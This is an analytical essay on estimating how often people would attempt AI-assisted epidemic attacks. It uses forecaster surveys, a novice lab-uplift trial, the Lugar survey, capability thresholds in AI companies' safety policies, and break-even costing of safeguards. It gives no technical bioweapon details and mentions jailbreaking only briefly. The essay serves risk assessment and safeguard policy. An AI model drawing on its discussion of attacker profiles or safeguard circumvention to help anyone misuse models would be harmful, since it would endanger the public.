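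Respondents then gave new forecasts for 13 scenarios about what AI could do. The experts' median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The lower figure for influenza is odd, because half of non-experts succeeding in a laboratory would be far stronger evidence of danger than a good test score. In the influenza scenario, the median fell back to 0.4% if AI companies took measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering forbidden requests) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

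The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team of virologists in April 2025. Most respondents had not expected AI to do this until after 2030. If the conditional forecasts were a good guide, a new survey should have produced a median near 1.5%.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, whose median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The question was essentially the same, but the respondents were a different group, and some may not have heard about o3. Even so, the result suggests that people's forecasts for a hypothetical situation are a poor guide to what forecasters will think once it is real.

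The later survey accompanied a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Of those with access to chatbots, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%, respectively. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results, their median estimate for an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that chatbots made novices five times as likely to succeed. The trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are much more capable.

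The forecasts behind these medians varied widely. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

Neither survey's outbreak forecast can be converted into an attempt rate, because both forecasts include laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and the rate also depends on how often attempts would succeed. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 0.3% a year and attributes a third of that, or 0.1%, to deliberate attacks. This implies a 1% annual chance of a capable attempt if one such attempt in ten would cause an epidemic of that kind, and a 10% chance if only one in 100 would.

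### Asking how many people would try

Williams and colleagues also asked about attempts directly. According to Righetti, who worked on the survey, respondents estimated what proportion of people in several groups would, in 2026, "spend at least 1-month trying" to create an epidemic weapon, intending to kill more than 10,000 people. This closely matches the definition of an attempt in Righetti's model.

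Righetti summarises the answers as 1 to 100 per million for biologists with doctorates and 0.01 to 100 per million for science graduates, although some answers were higher. His model has roughly 20 million science graduates, so 0.01 per million means one attempt every five years, and 100 per million means 2,000 people a year.

Righetti gives these answers little weight because some seem unreasonably high, which suggests that people misread the question. Two respondents gave a rate of one in 1,000, which would mean 20,000 attempts a year if it applied to those science graduates. People aren't used to thinking in parts per million, so someone might enter 0.01% to mean "almost nobody" without realizing that it equals 100 per million.

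The answers also fit poorly with the same survey's epidemic forecast. In his appendix, Righetti gives a central answer of about 10 per million for experts, apparently meaning trained biologists, or 1.5 attempts a year among 150,000 people. With Righetti's figures for success in the laboratory, success in practice and the chance that a virus spreads, those attempts alone would cause an epidemic in about 4% of years. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. Part of the gap arises because Righetti counts epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths, and the respondents may have thought success much less likely than he does. But few of them would accept the result of combining their attempt rate with his success rates.

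Righetti treats the whole range as an upper bound. This is reasonable for the highest answers but not for the lowest, because the bottom of the range for science graduates is below the 0.03 per million he adopts.

### The review of Righetti's estimates

Righetti also had six subject experts and five superforecasters review his model in March and April 2025. He gave them a draft with his evidence and estimates and advised them to spend about five hours on the review. He paid the experts $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400 each. Each reviewer gave a low and a high value for every term in the model, saw what those values implied, and then made a final estimate, which could differ from the model's result. They then saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own.

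| Annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone actor | Before the AI system | With the AI system and no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Median of all 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Median of the six subject experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |

The reviewers' estimates were close to Righetti's, especially given how wide the ranges were. The subject experts expected AI to multiply the risk by three, compared with Righetti's seven. They thought AI would increase the number of capable actors from 75,000 to 350,000, whereas he expected 981,000.

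The medians agree more closely than the individual estimates did. For some terms, one reviewer's 90% range didn't overlap with another's. The median superforecaster's range for science graduates' willingness to try was 0.01 to 1 per million, about three times as high as Righetti's. Reviewers also disagreed about the direction of basic effects. Four thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, and two thought they were more likely to.

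### Whether agreement is independent evidence

The reviewers' agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because they had all read the same draft. A reviewer with no strong view about how many biologists want to cause an epidemic will probably stay near the draft's figure. Righetti acknowledges this, and describes the review as accepting a risk of anchoring in exchange for better-informed answers.

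The reviewers also had ties to the evidence. Gary Ackerman helped create the POICN database and founded the START division that studies unconventional weapons, and Righetti's historical counts come partly from START. Rocco Casagrande owns Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy whose work Righetti used to estimate the chance that a virus would spread. Righetti thanks both men as people he consulted for the report. The superforecasters had all taken part in the survey by Williams and colleagues, and the institute recommended them because they gave high-quality answers. The reviewers were well placed to find mistakes in the draft but couldn't supply a separate measurement.

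A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If n people's errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of a smaller number of independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 11 reviewers provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand would provide no more than two. Nobody knows the true correlation, but people who all rely on Aum Shinrikyo, the anthrax letters and a few dozen failed plots are likely to make similar mistakes.

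Groups agreed less in an earlier exercise, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its organisers kept the most sensitive questions about pathogens out of the group discussions. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median biorisk expert gave a 3% chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen, compared with 0.8% for the median superforecaster. For human extinction, the figures were 1% and 0.01%. The experts predicted more biological attacks that would kill at least 1,000 people than the superforecasters did, but fewer that would kill at least 100,000.

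In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasts of an outbreak moved much closer together in the second round. By then respondents had seen both the trial results and one another's forecasts, so it is hard to tell how much they had learned from the trial and how much they had moved towards the group.

### The Lugar survey

The best-known older forecasts come from a survey of 85 specialists in weapons and national security about CBRN attacks, which US Senator Richard Lugar published in 2005. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reviewed the survey for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

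| Event | Median, within 5 years | Median, within 10 years | Average, within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a nuclear explosion, anywhere | 10% | 20% | 29% |
| Major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 15% | 15% | 31% |
| Radiological "dirty bomb" affecting a major part of a city | 25% | 40% | 40% |

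For every event, the ten-year answers ran from 0% to 100%. All the questions concerned successful attacks, not attempts.

Lugar wanted his survey to draw attention to the spread of weapons, and warned that it was not a scientific poll. He and his staff had chosen 132 people they knew. Many of the answers look like rough guesses. About 12% of them fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the neighbouring bands, probably because people said 50% when they had no idea. The median for a chemical attack was the same over five years as over ten, which would leave no risk in the second five. Booker and colleagues found that the type of attack and the length of time explained only 8% of the variation in the answers. The rest presumably depended on who was answering.

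According to Booker and colleagues, none of these attacks had happened by 2024. (The survey didn't define "numerous" deaths, so it is debatable whether the chemical attacks in Iraq count.) The researchers conclude that the experts predicted poorly, but this is too harsh on the median answers. If the four kinds of attack are independent, the ten-year medians imply a 33% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.6) that none would occur, so the outcome isn't very surprising.

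Lugar's report put the combined risk of an attack as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues couldn't reproduce either number, but combining the medians as above gives 48% and 67%, which may explain Lugar's figures. Many later documents repeated the survey's results without Lugar's warning, and Righetti also quotes the 50% figure.

### What quiet years can show

The Lugar survey does discredit its most alarmed respondents. Anyone who gave a 90% chance of a major biological attack within ten years thought that what happened had only a 10% chance. But the current debate is about much lower probabilities, such as whether the annual risk is 1% or 0.1%. A likelihood ratio compares how well two forecasts predicted the same outcome. For ten years without an attack, it is

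(1 − 0.001)¹⁰ / (1 − 0.01)¹⁰ = 0.990 / 0.904 = 1.09

The decade without an attack favours the lower forecast by only 1.09 to 1. Someone who started out thinking the two forecasts equally likely would now give the lower one a 52% probability. About 250 years without an attack would favour it by ten to one. A single attack would shift the odds towards the higher forecast by about ten to one.

Questions on forecasting platforms have the same weakness. Righetti mentions one that Metaculus opened in 2016 about a significant bioterrorist attack by 2020. None occurred, as nearly any forecaster would have expected. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* covers events before 2030, but counts accidental releases as well as attacks. It could therefore resolve "yes" because of an accident, or "no" despite any number of failed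 attempts at misuse.

Forecasts of attempts would be much easier to test than forecasts of successes, because attempts should be more common. Righetti's central rates imply 2.6 attempts a year by everyone with the means. A single year without any attempts would be about ten times as likely under a forecast one-tenth as high. But records of attempts are incomplete, which again makes the forecasts hard to test in practice.

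Researchers can also test forecasters on related questions that have clear answers. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 respondents who had best predicted the results of the laboratory trial. Their median estimate of the probability of an outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. It fell to 0.10% after they learned the results. Their accuracy on the trial is some reason to prefer their lower estimates. But predicting the trial required judging novices' laboratory skills, which may have little to do with judging how many people want to start an epidemic.

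## Which decisions need an attempt rate

Estimates of how often a capable actor would try to start an epidemic range from about once in 12 years, the highest rate in Righetti's interval, to once in 3,000 years, if his appendix is right about how few people would try. Some decisions are the same anywhere in that range. Analysts without a good rate can leave it out by assuming that an attack will happen, estimate it roughly, or calculate how high the rate would have to be to justify a safeguard's cost.

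### Assuming that an attack will happen

Nuclear plants plan their physical protection as if an attack were certain. In the risk formula, this means setting the frequency to one:

conditional risk = 1 × probability that the defences fail × consequence

Every American nuclear plant must be able to defeat a hypothetical attacking force, called the design-basis threat, but nobody has to estimate how often such a force will attack. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* describes well-trained people, "willing to kill or be killed", who have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and help from an insider. Plants must also prepare for vehicle bombs on land and water, and for a cyberattack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) requires them to defend against such attackers "with high assurance".

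Likelihood still affects the choice of attacker. After September 11, 2001, some members of the public told the NRC that plants should have to defeat about 19 attackers, the number of hijackers that day. The NRC disagreed, noting that one US government report described four separate hijackings while the FBI counted a single act by four teams. It then set the size of the attacking force partly by statistical analysis. The regulation also leaves out attacks from the air, which the NRC thought airports and airlines were better placed to prevent. In effect, the regulation assigns a frequency of one to attackers who fit the specification and zero to any who are stronger.

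Under this convention, nobody can compare or add the resulting risks. Huning and Harrison note that without frequencies it is hard to weigh security measures against safety equipment. Suppose a plant can afford either a new barrier or a new generator. The barrier would cut the chance that an attack succeeds from 10% to 5%. The generator would cut the frequency of an equally harmful accident from two in 100,000 years to one. The barrier's reduction is 0.05 per attack, and the generator's is 0.00001 per year. Setting the attack frequency to one ignores this difference in units and makes the barrier appear to remove 5,000 times as much risk. If attacks come less than once in 5,000 years, the generator reduces risk more.

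Adding the risks from different kinds of attack also requires attempt rates. If 10% of truck bombs and 20% of cyberattacks against a plant would succeed, we can calculate the plant's total risk only after estimating how often each kind of attack occurs.

Some security analysts want to rank risks without using attack frequencies. *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)* (Wyss, 2022) recommends ranking attacks by difficulty and potential damage, then dealing with the easy and damaging ones first. Difficulty depends on things a defender can study, such as how many people an attack needs, how much training they require and how rare their tools are. It also changes more slowly than attackers' intentions.

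This method helps a defender decide where to spend the next dollar, but not when to stop spending. Wyss proposes that managers ask whether the easiest attacks are difficult enough to deter the adversaries they worry about. To answer, managers need to know something about those adversaries and, if deterrence is imperfect, how many there are.

### Capability thresholds at AI companies

AI companies similarly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its main CBRN threshold at a model that "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", if the additional expected harm would be severe. The actor and the scenario correspond to the design-basis threat. Evaluators test whether a model would help such an actor, which doesn't require knowing how many such actors exist.

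Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also specifies which attackers it considers. For known chemical and biological weapons, they are people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new ones, they are a well-resourced team, which might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs. Anthropic says it chose realistic kinds of team, so its choice of attacker also depends on a judgement about likelihood.

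Crossing a capability threshold has consequences regardless of how many people want to misuse the model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards.

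The main advantage of capability thresholds is that companies can test a model against them before releasing it, whereas they can count attempts to misuse it only afterwards. But a company whose model crosses one threshold for biology and another for cyberattacks can't tell from this which risk is larger or how large the two are combined. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that capability scores are an input to a risk model rather than its result.

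Google reintroduces the attempt rate when it decides how strong safeguards must be. Its assessors may consider whether past data suggest that people are likely to attempt misuse, and can accept weaker safeguards if attempts seem unlikely. This is reasonable in principle, but a low count of detected misuse may mean that detection is poor or that existing safeguards are deterring attempts.

Anthropic's policy asks developers for a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Whether this requires an attempt rate depends on what "significantly" means. In Righetti's main scenario, an AI system without safeguards makes an epidemic about seven times as likely. If "significantly" refers to that ratio, the system fails the test whether the annual chance started at 0.15% or 0.005%. Judging the absolute increase does require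 an attempt rate, because the system raises the annual chance by about 0.85 percentage points in the first case and 0.03 in the second, and a developer might reasonably treat those differently.

The company has also taken on a task that does need absolute figures. Anthropic (2026) describes its new Risk Reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models, and the policy says the reports will explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Weighing a sevenfold increase against a benefit requires knowing the baseline.

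### Putting a number on the rate

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also goes beyond thresholds by calling on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks, as Touzet and colleagues note. They define risk modelling as tracing the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe the outcome would be. For misuse, one of those steps is a person's decision to attempt it.

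They suggest that regulators could compare developers' results with a limit fixed in advance. Suppose the limit is one catastrophe in 10,000 years, safeguards stop 90% of capable attempts, and one in five of the rest causes a catastrophe. The model meets the limit only if there is less than one capable attempt in 200 years:

0.0001 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.005 a year

The model would fail at Righetti's central rate of one a century and pass at the bottom of his interval. The regulator could therefore know exactly how well the safeguards work and still be unable to decide whether the model passes.

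A rough estimate can still be useful. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the nuclear industry's method to a field without accident records. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, such as powers of ten. They write down their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. Because the estimates are absolute, assessors can use them to compare different risks, which they can't do with conditional estimates.

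Broad bands suit the quality of the evidence, but Righetti's interval for capable attempts still spans nearly two orders of magnitude. If an assessor chooses one band for the whole path from an AI model to an epidemic, readers also can't tell whether a low band means that few people would try or that few would succeed. These possibilities call for different safeguards, and new evidence might change the estimate of only one. It would be better to give the attempt rate its own band.

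In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) address the likelihood of malicious use without calculating a rate. They ask whether a system could be used for a particular harmful purpose at all (plausibility), how well it would serve that purpose (performance), and whether people actually use it that way (observed use). They reason that attackers are more likely to use a system that is more useful to them.

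The FBI's phishing figures for 2023 showed no notable rise after ChatGPT's release, which is a reason to be cautious about that inference. Observed use is more direct evidence, but Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that malicious users hide what they do and that their intentions are hard to establish. The framework can help a company decide what to test and which worries to take seriously. To decide how much to spend, the company would also need to estimate how many people would attempt misuse.

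A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues say that safety cases don't aim to estimate how likely or severe a risk is, although they can include numbers. In an example safety case that Joshua Clymer and colleagues published in 2025, a hypothetical developer measures how much effort it takes to get around its safeguards against misuse, then uses a quantitative model to estimate how much that effort would discourage misuse.

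Such a model could show that safeguards stop 90% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, whether there are ten attempts or a thousand. To show that the remaining harm is below a certain number of deaths a year, the developer would also need to know how many people try.

### The rate at which a safeguard pays for itself

Break-even analysis avoids estimating the rate at the start. The analyst works out how often attacks would have to occur for a safeguard to be worth its cost, then asks whether the true rate is likely to be higher or lower. Mark Stewart and John Mueller have applied the method to aviation security. The formula is

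break-even rate = yearly cost / (share of attempts stopped × loss per attempt)

For epidemic terrorism, Righetti's figures imply an average of 500,000 deaths per capable attempt (a 20% chance of 2.5 million). If we value each death at $8 million, the average loss per attempt is $4 trillion. The table applies this figure to four safeguards that would each stop half of capable attempts. Their costs are illustrative.

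| Yearly cost | Break-even rate | Worth it at one attempt in 1,000 years? | At one in 100 years? | At one in 12 years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | One in 20,000 years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $1 billion | One in 2,000 years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $10 billion | One in 200 years | No | Yes | Yes |
| $100 billion | One in 20 years | No | No | Yes |

The three rates are the bottom, centre and top of Righetti's interval. A $100 million safeguard, such as a filter and a team of reviewers, is worthwhile at all three, and would still be worthwhile at one attempt in 3,000 years. A $10 billion restriction, such as withholding a useful model from most biologists, is worthwhile at the centre but not at the bottom, so its supporters and opponents could both cite the same estimate.

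This comparison needs adjusting because Righetti's interval describes the world before the AI system in his main scenario, and a restriction on that system can stop only the attempts the system makes possible. In his central estimates, capable attempts rise from 0.008 to 0.057 a year, so the system adds roughly one every 20 years. Stopping half of the added attempts would avoid an average loss of about $98 billion a year, nearly ten times the cost of the $10 billion restriction. If people are 30 times less willing to try, as Righetti suggests in his appendix, the avoided loss falls to about $3 billion a year and the restriction costs more than it saves. The $100 million safeguard would still save more than 30 times its cost.

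The real costs of safeguards are seldom public. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, which would be $2 billion a year on $10 billion of computing. If monitoring stopped half of all attempts at a cyberattack that would cause $100 billion of damage, it would pay for itself at one such attempt every 25 years. This break-even rate is much higher than the one for the epidemic safeguards because the assumed loss is 40 times smaller.

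The method also works for decisions to remove safeguards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that its proposed changes to security and drug-testing rules would save about $45 million a year. If a successful attack on a plant cost $100 billion, the changes would be worthwhile as long as they led to less than one additional successful attack in about 2,200 years. An official who can't estimate how often attacks happen may still be able to judge whether dropping a requirement could add that many successful ones.

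Break-even analysis moves some of the uncertainty from the attempt rate to the other terms. The share of attempts stopped is easy to overstate, because people who are blocked can switch to another company's model. If half of them do so and carry on as before, a safeguard that blocks 50% of attempts prevents only 25%, and the break-even rate doubles. But the share should also include attempts that people never start because they expect the safeguard to stop them.

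The loss depends on whose deaths are counted. An epidemic would kill people everywhere, and about 4% of the world's population lives in the United States. If deaths were spread evenly and an American regulator counted only American ones, the loss per attempt would fall from $4 trillion to $160 billion. The $100 million safeguard would then break even at one attempt every 800 years, and the $10 billion restriction at one every eight years. Counting only American deaths raises these break-even rates by a factor of 25, which is more than many disagreements about the attempt rate would change the result.

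### Choices that survive a tenfold error

If there is one capable attempt a century, a safeguard that stops half of such attempts is worth $20 billion a year. If the true rate could be ten times lower or higher, the safeguard could be worth anywhere from $2 billion to $200 billion a year. It is therefore worth having if it costs less than $2 billion a year, and not if it costs more than $200 billion. The decision depends on the attempt rate only when the cost falls between those figures.

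If the estimated loss per attempt could also be ten times too high, the lower limit falls to $200 million, and the $100 million safeguard still passes. The safeguard would narrowly fail for the regulator who counts only American deaths, because a tenfold lower rate would reduce its value to $80 million a year.

Choices between safeguards against the same attempts depend even less on the attempt rate. If two filters cost the same and one stops 50% of capable attempts while the other stops 30%, the first is better at any attempt rate. A company can improve its defences for a long time without knowing the rate, as nuclear plants have done. The rate matters when the company chooses between a biology filter and a cybersecurity filter, because one kind of attempt may be thousands of times as common as the other.

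Wyss opposes using attack probabilities for most long-term security decisions, but thinks they may help with broad comparisons of very different risks. He also accepts them for short-term decisions when intelligence points to particular targets. For example, a warning that a group is seeking a biologist could justify a month of extra checks that would be too expensive to keep up for years. That decision depends on the attempt rate over the next month, and a long-run average would be a poor guide to it.

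Some decisions leave no room for a tenfold error in the attempt rate. If a regulator sets a limit on total risk, a tenfold error in the attempt rate produces a tenfold error in the risk estimate it compares with that limit. A government has the same problem when it divides its budget between misuse of AI and natural pandemics, whose frequency it can estimate from history. Better evidence on attempts would be most valuable for these decisions and for decisions about restrictions that cost billions of dollars a year. Even a perfect estimate would probably not change whether a company should use a cheap filter.
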